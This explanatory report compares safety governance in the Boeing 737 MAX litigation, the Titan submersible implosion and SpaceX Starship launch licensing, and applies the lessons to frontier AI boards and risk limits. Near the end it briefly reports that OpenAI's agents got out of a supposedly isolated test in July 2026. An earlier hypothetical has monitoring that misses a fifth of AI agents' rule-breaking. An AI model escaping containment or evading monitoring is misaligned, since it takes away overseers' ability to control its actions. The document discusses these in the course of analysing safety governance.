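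Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to leave it out of their manuals. Boeing wanted to sell the MAX as a plane that 737 pilots could fly without training in a simulator, and had promised one airline a discount of $1 million a plane if its pilots needed that training. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a fault within about four seconds. A committee of the House of Representatives found in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

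On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. In both cases, a false sensor reading had triggered the flight-control software, MCAS. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. That explanation is correct but incomplete, because it omits the decision to let MCAS move the tail stabilizer based on a single sensor.

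### What reached Boeing's board

Delaware law lets shareholders inspect some of a company's records before they sue, and Boeing had handed over hundreds of thousands of pages. If the directors had discussed safety regularly, those pages should have contained some trace of it. The shareholders sued on Boeing's behalf, and at this stage the court had to accept the facts they alleged.

By their account, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for the safety of its aircraft before the crashes. The audit committee dealt mostly with financial risk. The board set aside no regular time for safety, and managers had no standing instruction to report on it. When they briefed the directors on the MAX, they mainly discussed its cost, its schedule and its competition with Airbus. Boeing had internal channels for safety complaints, but none of them led to the board. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior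 manager at the factory that built the plane, told the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes, and asked him to stop the production line. Investigators did not find that factory errors caused the crashes, but a board responsible for an airliner would still want to hear of such a request.

The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first messaged the directors about a week after the Lion Air crash. Their first joint call came more than three weeks after the crash, and attendance was optional. By then the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the software. Muilenburg assured the directors that the plane was safe, and they accepted this. In February 2019 they considered their own investigation but decided to wait for the official ones to finish. The Ethiopian plane crashed the following month, and in April the board set up its first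 committee on aircraft safety.

### The 2021 ruling

On 7 September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the case against the directors to continue because the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of oversight failure. They alleged that the board had no system for hearing about safety before the first crash, and that it then failed to treat the crash as a warning. Boeing's compliance with FAA rules did not help the directors, for the same reason that government inspections had not helped Blue Bell's. Zurn also relied on press interviews in which the lead director, David Calhoun, had described a much quicker and more thorough response than the records supported. The interviews suggested that the board knew what it should have done, which made its failure to do it look more like bad faith.

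She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers (Potter Anderson, *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places the decision in a series of product-safety rulings that followed what lawyers call a "corporate trauma". That pattern should worry anyone who hopes the duty will prevent accidents. Like the students in the drawbridge experiment, judges may also be finding fault because they know the outcome.

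The defence that critics are judging the directors in hindsight is stronger for their conduct before the Lion Air crash of October 2018 than after it. Before the crash, a safety committee, which the board lacked, might have learned nothing useful, since Boeing's engineers had not rated a failure of MCAS as catastrophic and a summary for directors would probably have repeated their rating. But the board knew about the crash when it made its later decisions, and the crash of a new airliner clearly calls for questions. The directors' best answer for this period is that the FAA also kept the MAX flying, even though the agency estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime.

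The directors settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing. The grounding of the MAX had cost the company about $20 billion. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation or product safety, and an ombudsperson to hear concerns from some of its employees.

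Shareholders filed a second oversight suit after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024. The Court of Chancery dismissed it on 13 August 2026, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*. By 2024 Boeing's board had maintained a safety committee for nearly five years, so shareholders would have struggled to argue that no reporting system existed. Without that argument, shareholders generally have to prove that directors received specific warnings and consciously did nothing. A board can therefore satisfy much of its oversight duty by setting up a committee, even if the aircraft don't get safer.

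### The criminal case

In January 2021 prosecutors brought a narrower case, charging Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States because two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about how MCAS worked. The same day, they filed a deferred prosecution agreement to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept its promises. Boeing admitted responsibility for the pilots' conduct and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Prosecutors were lenient partly because, according to the agreement, senior management had not facilitated the deception. Leaders' lack of involvement with the cockpit software thus helped Boeing with prosecutors, although in Delaware a similar lack of involvement counted against its directors. A jury later acquitted Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot and the only individual charged.

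The victims' families had not known about the negotiations. Judge Reed O'Connor, in Texas, ruled that prosecutors had broken the law by not consulting the families, but that they had made a legal error and had not acted in bad faith. The Justice Department's *United States v. Boeing Company* records that Boeing appeared before him on 26 January 2023 and pleaded not guilty, although it had already admitted the facts behind the charge.

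In May 2024, four months after the Alaska Airlines accident, the Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. The families' lawyer writes on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that O'Connor rejected that deal in December 2024 as contrary to the public interest. In May 2025 the Department, under a new administration, signed a non-prosecution agreement instead of going to trial. The agreement committed Boeing to about $1.1 billion in penalties, payments to the families and spending on compliance. McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026) reports that prosecutors gave the risk of an acquittal as a reason.

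O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he thought he had no power to refuse. He said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026. It held that prosecutors had consulted the families enough about the 2025 agreement, and that crime victims have no general right to appeal a decision to drop a case. In May it declined to rehear the matter (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Boeing therefore has no conviction over the crashes, although prosecutors can bring the charge again if the company breaks the 2025 agreement.

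### Would the duty cover AI safety?

Jeffrey Saviano, who teaches AI governance at the MIT Sloan School of Management, thinks directors of companies using AI should take the Boeing case personally. Stackpole's *AI ethics and governance* reports that he sees a "direct line" from the case to how they need to think about their AI systems. This is sensible advice to a board, but it overstates the law. Stanford Law School argues that safety and control could plausibly be treated as "mission critical" at a company whose products depend on AI that improves itself, though as of March 2026 no court had extended *Marchand* in that way.

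The main obstacle is a case about SolarWinds, a software company. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in its updates and used them to break into customers' networks, including those of several federal agencies. Shareholders sued, alleging that the board had neglected cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim because the shareholders had not pleaded facts that showed bad faith, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed. Delaware's courts have been unwilling to hold directors liable for failing to monitor an ordinary business risk. They are more willing when directors have ignored warnings or allowed the company to break the law. *Marchand* and *Boeing* also both concerned physical safety in a regulated industry.

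An AI company faces both kinds of risk. If its model gives unreliable answers and customers leave, that is a business risk. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or can get around its developer's controls, the danger is much more like contaminated ice cream. However, shareholders have fewer legal requirements to cite, because no regulator certifies AI models as the FAA certifies aircraft. California's reporting duties for the largest developers narrow this gap, since directors must at least try to make sure the company obeys them.

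Suppose the directors of an AI company get quarterly figures on revenue and computing power but have never arranged to see the results of its safety tests. If a dangerous model then leads to heavy fines, shareholders could argue that the board had no reporting system for the company's central risk. Suppose instead that the directors see the results, learn that the company's monitoring misses a fifth of its AI agents' rule-breaking, question the head of safety and approve a release with extra safeguards. Even if they are badly wrong, the business judgment rule would probably protect them because they made an informed decision. If they had read the same report and moved on to the next agenda item, a court might conclude that they had consciously ignored a warning.

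Stanford Law School advises companies' lawyers to present the control of self-improving AI to the board as a legal and safety obligation rather than a matter of efficiency. This would make it harder for directors to claim later that they thought it was only a business risk. It also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep alarming documents from the board, although directors can also breach their duty of oversight by failing to set up a system for reporting such risks to them. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas. At an AI company, those officers would include the heads of research and safety.

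Shareholders may now find it harder to get evidence than they did in the Boeing lawsuit, where Muilenburg's emails to his directors were an important part of the case against them. In March 2025, Delaware narrowed the records that shareholders can normally inspect before suing, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers.

### Who controls the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both try to give someone other than investors a say over safety. Both run their businesses through public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

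Under the structure that OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The Foundation held about a quarter of the shares at the time. The Foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. OpenAI also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that on questions of safety and security its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This goes further than ordinary corporate law. However, when the structure began, almost the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

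Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the right to choose a majority of the directors, phased in over several years. The trust cannot block a model directly, so its influence depends on whom it appoints. Shareholders have final authority over the trust, because a large enough majority of them can change its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has described this as a safeguard in case the experiment fails.

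Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, doubts that any such design can hold. He wrote in December 2023, soon after OpenAI's earlier non-profit board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for being "not consistently candid". The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but Microsoft and other investors objected, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week with a largely new board. Tallarita's article, as summarised by Board Agenda, uses the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term "amoral drift" to describe how profit gradually overcomes a company's social purpose. He thought nobody had yet designed a structure to prevent it. He thought the best hope for private governance was to make safety profitable, but that in the long run only governments could handle a catastrophic risk.

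The episode is good evidence that a legal power is of little use if exercising it would destroy the company. It is weaker evidence about safety because the board never told the public about a specific danger. If the directors had refused to release a model after it failed a test, and said so, they might have kept more of the staff on their side.

Tallarita also wanted directors with more "cognitive distance" from the people who build AI. He thought the board that dismissed Altman might have had too many AI experts, and that its more conventional successor might also have too little distance. The Boeing settlement instead added technical experience. A board probably needs both kinds of director, some to understand a safety report and others to question its assumptions.

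### Whom the duty protects

The families of the 346 people killed had no claim in the Delaware case. Directors owe the duty of oversight to the company and its shareholders, so the $237.5 million went to Boeing, whose software had caused the crashes. The families had to sue Boeing separately, and some of those cases were still reaching juries seven years later. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded one family $29 million, according to BSS's *US jury awards $29 mn damages to Boeing 737 MAX victim's family* (2026). Victims would have little more power to sue if the company were a public benefit corporation. Only shareholders can enforce the balance that such a corporation's directors must strike, and they normally need to own at least 2 per cent of the shares to sue.

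The duty of oversight gives the public some protection when an accident would also ruin the company. Airlines stop buying a plane that crashes, so a board that looks after its shareholders has a strong reason to ask about safety. The interests of shareholders and the public diverge when the possible harm is much larger than the company. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could spend $1 billion on a precaution that removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society, ten times its cost. But shareholders can lose no more than $100 billion, so it is worth only $100 million to them, a tenth of its cost. A fully informed board that cared only about shareholders would not buy it, and the duty of oversight would give nobody grounds to complain. People outside the company have to rely on regulators, their own lawsuits, or a state willing to sue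 for them. California did so on 16 November 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported, when it sued OpenAI for allegedly endangering the public by building AI without adequate safeguards.

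## The Titan submersible: ignored warnings and passengers' consent

Unlike the passengers on the two Boeing 737 MAX flights, who had no reason to think they were taking an unusual risk, OceanGate's passengers had signed a waiver that called its submersible, *Titan*, experimental and warned that they could die. On 18 June 2023 *Titan* imploded about 3,350 metres down in the North Atlantic on its way to the wreck of the *Titanic*, instantly killing all five people aboard. They were Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, who was piloting; Paul-Henri Nargeolet, a French expert on the wreck; and three paying passengers, Hamish Harding, Shahzada Dawood and Dawood's 19-year-old son Suleman.

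The U.S. Coast Guard, in its *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), called the deaths preventable and blamed them mainly on OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering practice. The National Transportation Safety Board, in *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), also blamed the engineering. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada, in *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (2026), looked more closely at how the company judged risk. OceanGate offered its condolences to the families and said it had devoted its resources fully to cooperating with the Coast Guard, according to the BBC's *Titan implosion that killed all five on board was 'preventable', says report*.

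### Two hulls

Most deep-diving submersibles carry people in a steel or titanium sphere, the best shape for resisting pressure. Rush wanted a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. It would be lighter, so more kinds of ship could launch it, and it would hold five people instead of two or three. At first he planned to have it "classed", which means that a classification society, an independent body that sets standards for ships, reviews the design, watches the important tests and inspects the vessel regularly. OceanGate gave up on classing in 2018. Its first director of engineering told investigators that Rush thought classing would take too long and that he was under extreme pressure for funding.

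In January 2018 David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, gave Rush an inspection report on the first hull. He had seen "very visible signs of delamination and porosity" (separated layers of carbon fibre and small holes between them) in the pieces cut from the ends of the cylinder. Rush recorded their meeting on 19 January, and OceanGate dismissed Lochridge four days later.

Lochridge complained to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) under a law that protects seamen who report dangers. OceanGate sued him, partly for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and he dropped the complaint. An OSHA investigator and the responsible Coast Guard officer could not recall any contact between their agencies about the case. The Coast Guard now thinks a prompt investigation might have led OceanGate to obey the rules or abandon its *Titanic* trips.

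In March 2018, members of the Marine Technology Society's submarine committee drafted a letter to Rush expressing "unanimous concern" about his plans. They warned that his experimental approach could have results "from minor to catastrophic". Dozens of other people in the industry signed it. The society never formally sent the letter, but one signatory testified that Rush had received it and told him classing was "too expensive" and "not doable".

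During several dives in the Bahamas in 2019, people aboard *Titan* heard cracking sounds. That June an employee found a crack in the hull, which had by then made 13 dives deeper than 100 metres. The director of engineering told Rush the hull was no longer usable and refused to approve that summer's trip to the *Titanic*. OceanGate dismissed him soon afterwards, but it also cancelled the trip and, after more tests, scrapped the hull, so Rush did not ignore every warning.

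For the second hull, OceanGate switched to a different form of carbon fibre and tested two one-third scale models. Both failed, or were about to fail, at pressures well below those at the *Titanic*, apparently because the fibre had wrinkled. OceanGate and its contractor thought the models' small diameter had made the wrinkles worse. That was a reason to build a better model, but the company instead adopted a new method, gluing together five layers each about an inch thick, and went straight to the full-size hull. The wrinkles came back, and workers ground them flat, which cut through fibres.

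In early 2021 the hull survived four tests in a pressure chamber at simulated depths of 3,875 to 4,250 metres, deeper than the *Titanic*, which lies at about 3,800 metres. The tests showed that the hull could reach the wreck, but not how many times it could do so. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, normal practice would have been to put full-size hulls through hundreds or possibly thousands of test cycles.

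### What the monitoring data showed

OceanGate relied on a monitoring system to make up for the missing tests. Acoustic sensors detected the sound of breaking fibres, and strain gauges measured how much the hull deformed. Thirty loud events in a dive triggered a yellow warning. At 50 the warning turned red and the pilot had to abort. OceanGate had based these limits on earlier hulls and models, which it built differently. There was no audible alarm because Rush opposed one, according to The Jerusalem Post. To save the crew, a red warning at the depth of the *Titanic* would have had to come at least three and a half hours before the hull failed, because they needed that long to surface and get out.

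On 15 July 2022, as *Titan* came up from its 80th dive, people inside it and in a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. The sensors recorded a burst of noise, and some strain readings jumped. Staff and passengers were told that the hull had shifted in its metal cradle. After looking at the data, Rush told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens."

A sound hull deforms in proportion to the pressure on it, so a graph of strain against depth should be a straight line. OceanGate plotted strain and depth side by side against time, which made it hard to compare dives. When the NTSB plotted strain against depth after the accident, the line was straight through dive 80. On the next three dives, some gauges produced a curve in roughly the first 500 metres and a straight line below that. The NTSB's explanation is that some of the glued layers had separated. Near the surface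 the loose layers moved separately, but deeper down the pressure squeezed them together and they behaved like a single wall again. The glue on one piece of wreckage had rubbed flat before the implosion, which supports this explanation.

The Canadian investigators found the same curve but could not tell whether the bang had caused the damage, because OceanGate never inspected the hull thoroughly, which would have meant taking *Titan* apart. Redrawing the graph would have taken an engineer perhaps an afternoon, so in Learned Hand's terms the burden of that precaution was very small. Sea Technology's *USCG Report* says the Coast Guard concluded that OceanGate should have analysed the data and acted on it during the 2022 season.

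*Titan* made two more dives to the *Titanic* that month and one shallower dive. OceanGate then left it uncovered in an outdoor car park in Newfoundland until February 2023. Courthouse News reports that the Coast Guard attributed this to a shortage of money. Water in the hull may have frozen and widened the gaps, but nobody has been able to show that it did. None of *Titan*'s four dives in the spring of 2023 went below ten metres, so the hull did not come under serious pressure again until the day it failed.

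### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced this term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) to describe how people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing seven astronauts, because hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had first found a ring damaged by hot gas in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. The design did not allow for any such damage, but the seal had held, and they calculated that it could survive worse. As more damaged rings came back, NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, judged the risk acceptable each time. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised waiting for warmer weather, because cold made the rings less flexible. NASA managers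 challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

Vaughan concluded that managers had largely followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to the schedule. In her account, years of formal reviews had turned a design fault into an accepted risk.

*Titan*'s last full season fits this pattern. The dives after the bang went well, which must have made the bang seem harmless. OceanGate staff on the final expedition told investigators that the biggest hazard was moving people around in small boats. But *Titan*'s record was very weak evidence of safety. If each dive to the *Titanic* had carried a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, 13 safe dives in a row would still have happened about one time in four (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). The passengers on the last dive paid a total of $650,000. If cancelling would have cost roughly that much, and each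 of the five lives counts as $10 million, then under Hand's formula OceanGate had to cancel if the chance of an implosion was above 1.3 per cent. Thirteen safe dives could not come close to ruling out a risk that high, and a hull that weakens with use becomes more dangerous with each dive.

The earlier years fit Vaughan's account much less well. At NASA, the people responsible for the rings came to agree that the damage was acceptable, and managers went through the required reviews. OceanGate avoided outside review, and its heads of marine operations and engineering lost their jobs after objecting plainly. US law requires a Coast Guard inspection for a small submersible with even one paying passenger, so OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists". Rush received several warnings about this label, including one in 2017 from a Coast Guard Reserve officer whom OceanGate had hired (Carrier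 Management, 2025). A former employee testified that Rush had threatened to "buy himself a congressman" if the Coast Guard became a problem.

Rush therefore overrode the early warnings knowingly, and that made the later ones easier to miss. By 2022 the director of engineering, who had to help judge what a bang in a carbon-fibre hull meant, was a software engineer. The Canadian investigators found that experts had kept leaving the company, some because it had rebuffed their safety concerns, and that groupthink and confirmation bias probably affected those who remained. The operations manager, however, said that Rush "preached" safety, and an electrical engineer said the company encouraged staff to speak up. But the Coast Guard found that OceanGate used dismissals and the threat of them to discourage people from raising concerns. The law already prohibited retaliation against seamen, as newer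 laws do for some employees of AI companies, but it helped Lochridge little because no prompt investigation followed.

### The offence Rush might have faced

If Rush had lived, the Coast Guard's investigators would have referred him to the Justice Department for a criminal investigation, GeekWire reports. The suspected offence was manslaughter, according to the radio station WCMY. The federal statute that fits best is section 1115 of the criminal code, often called seaman's manslaughter. It carries up to ten years in prison for a captain whose "misconduct, negligence, or inattention" to his duties causes a death. Courts have held that ordinary negligence is enough, so prosecutors would not have had to prove that Rush knew the hull was dangerous. An executive of the company that owns the vessel is guilty only if he acted "knowingly and willfully". Rush was both, so piloting *Titan* himself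 exposed him to the charge that is easier to prove. Prosecutors also charged Vidrine and Kaluza, BP's representatives on the *Deepwater Horizon*, under this section, but the courts ruled that it did not cover men whose job was drilling rather than running the vessel.

Michigan Public (2025) reports that the Coast Guard found Rush negligent. Whether he was also reckless depends on what he believed. In the meeting he recorded with Lochridge, he said that diving in *Titan* would be "one of the safest things I will ever do". If he still believed that in 2023, a jury applying the Model Penal Code might have hesitated to find that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk. But recklessness did not require him to know which layers of the hull had separated. He knew that the first hull had cracked, the scale models had failed, experts feared a catastrophe and nobody had established how long the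 second hull would last. A jury could reasonably have decided that he saw the danger and persuaded himself to dismiss it. The case for recklessness is even stronger under the Restatement's civil test of obvious facts.

The Coast Guard went further and said that Rush's leadership had made an implosion "almost a certainty" (quoted in Fox News' *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report*). This sounds like hindsight. A better criticism is that Rush sold seats when nobody at OceanGate could have said whether the chance of an implosion was 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000.

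### Does certification slow innovation?

In a 2019 blog post, OceanGate defended its decision not to class *Titan*. It argued that classing does not ensure that an operator follows safe procedures on every dive, and that bringing outsiders up to speed on each innovation before real-world testing was "anathema to rapid innovation". Both points have some merit. On the second, there was no recognised standard for carbon-fibre hulls, so a classification society would have had to work out with OceanGate what counted as safe, which would have taken time and money.

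However, classification societies do have a procedure for approving new technology. The NTSB lists nine other submersibles that can carry people below 4,000 metres. All are classed or meet a military standard, though none carries tourists. One, the *Limiting Factor*, is rated to 11,000 metres, but its crew sits in a titanium sphere, so its approval does not show that *Titan* would have passed. A society might well have rejected *Titan* or insisted on tests that OceanGate could not afford.

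But certification need not have stopped OceanGate from experimenting. The company could have cycled an empty hull in a pressure chamber, or sent it down repeatedly without a crew, until it failed. The engineers would then have learned what they most needed to know, which was how many dives the hull could survive and what the sensors would record before it gave way. These tests would also have destroyed an expensive hull, and OceanGate was short of money. *Titan* and its launch platform together were worth about $4.2 million. OceanGate wanted to avoid the delay before it could take paying customers, but a new technology can develop without paying customers. The Coast Guard has since recommended that submersibles meet the standards of an outside organisation it recognises, as ships do (gCaptain's *Titan Tragedy Spurs Sweeping Safety Overhaul*).

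### Does it help that the boss was aboard?

Rush repeatedly dived in *Titan* himself. Like Vidrine's presence on the *Deepwater Horizon*, this is strong evidence that he did not expect to die. An executive who will be inside the hull also has a personal reason to worry about it that an executive in an office does not.

Sharing the danger suggests that Rush was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was careful, since a drunk driver also shares the danger he creates. Rush also had much more to gain than his passengers did. He had spent years building the company, which needed the fares, while they would get a few hours at a shipwreck. Someone may reasonably risk his life for work he has devoted himself to, but he cannot assume that a 19-year-old on a trip with his father would accept the same odds. Rush had also read the inspection report and the experts' letter. His presence may have misled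 people, since a passenger could easily conclude that the man who built *Titan* would not get into it if it were unsafe.

### What the passengers agreed to

Consent can make a risk acceptable when a person knows roughly how large it is and is free to refuse. Few people, for example, want the state to stop mountaineers from taking risks that no employer could impose on them. OceanGate's waiver was frank in some respects. The part that CBS reporter David Pogue read on television in 2022 described an experimental vessel that no regulatory body had approved or certified, and listed injury, disability, emotional trauma and death as possible results.

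The word "experimental" could describe a vessel with new controls or one whose hull may be failing, so it did not tell passengers enough to judge the danger. They also needed to know that the first hull had cracked, the scale models had failed and the window's maker had certified it to only 1,000 metres. The Coast Guard found that Rush had instead created "a false sense of safety and security" by claiming large safety margins, misleading passengers about testing and exaggerating the number of test dives, as quoted by WCMY. OceanGate's dive numbers could also mislead, because the company counted the dives of both hulls in one series. The last dive was number 88, but the second hull had made only 38 dives before it, 21 of them to less than 200 metres.

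Someone who accepts a danger that has been described to them has not agreed to a larger one that was hidden. The law broadly reflects this. In most American states a waiver can block a claim for ordinary negligence but not one for gross negligence or recklessness, and a victim's consent is no defence to manslaughter. Nargeolet's estate is seeking $50 million from OceanGate in a Washington state court. Law360's *OceanGate Claims Explorer's Estate Withholding Critical Docs* reports the company's complaint that it has spent nearly a year asking for evidence of the alleged losses.

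US law on commercial spaceflight explicitly relies on passengers' consent. Since 2004, companies have been able to sell seats on a rocket without showing that it is safe for the people aboard. They must first tell each passenger in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle. They must also disclose in writing the known hazards, the possibility of unknown ones, and the number of flights, accidents and dangerous incidents the vehicle has had. Passengers must have a chance to ask questions before they sign. To give the industry time to learn, Congress has banned most federal safety rules for the people on board, and in 2024 it extended that ban until January 2028.

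Under a similar law, OceanGate could still have sold its dives, but it should have told its 2023 passengers about the bang. The company might have argued that a hull shifting in its cradle was not a dangerous incident. The main weakness of relying on consent is that the operator decides what its own warning signs mean before passing them on. An outside inspector would have had less reason to accept the convenient explanation. OceanGate could also have told its customers that it did not know how many dives the hull would survive. Some people would probably have gone anyway, but their consent would have been much better informed.

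Passengers can also consent only for themselves, and the crews of the eleven ships and four aircraft that searched for *Titan* had not signed waivers. American space law lets passengers accept danger for themselves but requires a licence that limits the danger to everyone else. Under this arrangement, SpaceX has flown uncrewed Starship rockets until they failed.

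## SpaceX Starship: destructive testing under a limit on public risk

Starship, which SpaceX launches from Boca Chica on the Texas coast, is about 120 metres tall and the most powerful rocket anyone has built. A booster, Super Heavy, lifts an upper stage toward space, and SpaceX wants to recover and reuse both. Since April 2023 the company has flown uncrewed prototypes that it knew might well explode, and many did. SpaceX thus found out how the rocket breaks before putting anyone inside it, which OceanGate had not done with its second hull.

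### The case for flying rockets that fail

Engineers can fire an engine on a stand and simulate a flight on a computer, but neither fully reproduces the heat, vibration and sloshing fuel of a real ascent. A company can spend years on analysis and fly only when it expects success, or it can fly early and fix whatever breaks. Flying early destroys hardware, but it exposes faults that nobody had thought to simulate. NASA put two astronauts on the space shuttle's first launch and a crew on every later one, so it never tested the O-rings in flight without people aboard.

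Early failures can also save money. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion a year and a prototype costs $100 million. If one flight reveals a fault that analysis would have taken six months to find, the company loses a $100 million rocket but avoids $500 million in programme costs.

This argument works only if the company alone bears the losses from a failure. It therefore matters that nobody is aboard, that people stay out of the areas where debris is likely to fall, that an automatic system destroys a rocket that strays, and that outside officials can withhold the licence. The first three contain the experiment, making a failure unlikely to hurt anyone who had no part in it. In the strictest form of containment, the rocket does not have enough energy to leave the area that the operator has cleared. A rocket built to reach orbit cannot meet that condition, so Starship relies on its destruct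 system and on a route with few people underneath. The destruct system can keep the rocket from reaching a city, but the pieces still fall elsewhere.

### A limit on expected casualties

The FAA licenses commercial launches. Its main safety rule for them, 14 CFR 450.101, limits a launch's expected casualties, the average number of people it would kill or seriously injure. Analysts calculate this by multiplying the harm from each possible accident by its probability and adding the results. The total for the public as a whole may not exceed 0.0001 per launch, or an average of one casualty per 10,000 launches. No individual member of the public may face more than a 1-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty. The limits are looser for people who work at neighbouring launch sites.

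A simplified calculation for one stretch of a flight is

expected casualties = P × A × D,

where P is the chance that the rocket breaks up there, A is the total area in which falling pieces would hurt anyone present, and D is the number of people per square kilometre.

Suppose a new rocket has a 1-in-50 chance of breaking up as it passes a coast. A break-up would drop 500 dangerous pieces, each threatening 10 square metres, so the total area threatened, A, is 5,000 square metres, or 0.005 square kilometres. The direct route crosses a coastal strip with 40 people per square kilometre, where a break-up would hurt 0.2 people on average. Multiplying by the 1-in-50 chance of a break-up gives 0.004 expected casualties, 40 times the limit. The company could instead route the rocket over sea where, after warnings to shipping, there is only one person per 100 square kilometres.

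| Proposed flight | Chance of break-up | People per km² | Expected casualties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the coast | 1 in 50 | 40 | 0.004 | Refusal, or a change of route |
| Out to sea | 1 in 50 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | Approval |
| Out to sea, certain to break up | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | Approval |
| Over the coast, with a proven rocket | 1 in 2,000 | 40 | 0.0001 | Approval, exactly at the limit |

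If every route from the launch site crossed populated areas, the FAA would have to refuse the launch until the company could show that the chance of a break-up was no more than 1 in 2,000, and a new rocket has no flight record to support that claim. Over the sea, even a rocket that was certain to break up would meet the limit on public risk. Engineers can therefore badly misjudge the chance of a break-up and still be right that the flight is safe for the public, which makes containment especially useful for experiments with new machines.

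A launch can stay within the limit on expected casualties and still risk a disaster. For example, a 1-in-a-million chance of hitting a crowd and hurting 50 people adds only 0.00005 expected casualties, half the limit. The FAA therefore has a separate requirement for what it calls high consequence events. The operator can meet it by using a destruct system, showing that the rocket is reliable enough, or showing that any foreseeable failure, if it happened, would cause no more than 0.001 casualties on average. The coastal route fails the last test because a break-up there would cause an average of 0.2 casualties.

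The regulations also govern how the company makes decisions. A safety official must have direct access to the person who gives final approval for launch, and that person must make sure someone addresses the official's concerns. If flight data contradict the assumptions behind the safety analysis, the operator must resolve the conflict before flying again. A similar rule would have required OceanGate to explain the bang before *Titan* dived again.

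### Britain's further requirement

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace and industrial safety, uses annual risk limits. Its guidance generally treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for a member of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapse in an underground road, the courts interpreted a similar phrase to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Hand's formula is less strict because it has no such margin.

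The American limit gives a company no reason to reduce risk further once it complies. If a launch has 0.00005 expected casualties and each is valued at $10 million, the expected harm is $500. An operator could skip a $300 precaution that would eliminate this harm and still comply. Hand's formula would require the precaution, and under the British test the operator might have to spend several times $500.

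A fixed numerical limit at least avoids the unclear rules Robinson complained about. The British test is less clear, because people can disagree about what is grossly disproportionate. It seems best to have both, as Britain does, with a limit that no company may exceed and a duty to take cheap precautions even when the risk is below that limit.

### Why frontier AI has no accepted figure

There is no accepted comparable limit for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Physics limits where a rocket's debris can fall, and a census shows roughly how many people live there. The harm from an AI model isn't confined to an area in this way, because people can use the model anywhere and copy its output. The harm also depends partly on what users are trying to do. Unlike an equipment failure, it can be deliberate, since a criminal might look for the conditions in which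 a model would cause the most damage.

P is even harder to estimate because there is no record of failures like the one rocket engineers have. For an accident that would kill a million people, a limit of 0.0001 expected casualties would require a probability below 1 in 10 billion, which no test could demonstrate. A government could set a less strict limit, but it would still need a credible way to check whether a company had met it.

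AI developers can use containment even without an agreed numerical limit on risk, for example by testing a model on computers cut off from the internet. This works only if the isolation holds, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly isolated test. SpaceX now also has an AI business, but it doesn't need a licence like the FAA's to test a model.

### The destruct command that worked too slowly

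Starship's first full flight, on 20 April 2023, is a poor example for the argument. Leaking fuel caught fire in the booster, and the fire cut the flight computer's connection to most of the engines, so SpaceX lost control of the rocket. Fortune (2023) reported that the rocket took nearly a minute to explode after the destruct system sent its command, much longer than expected. The engines had also smashed the concrete launch pad and scattered debris over hundreds of acres, but nobody was hurt.

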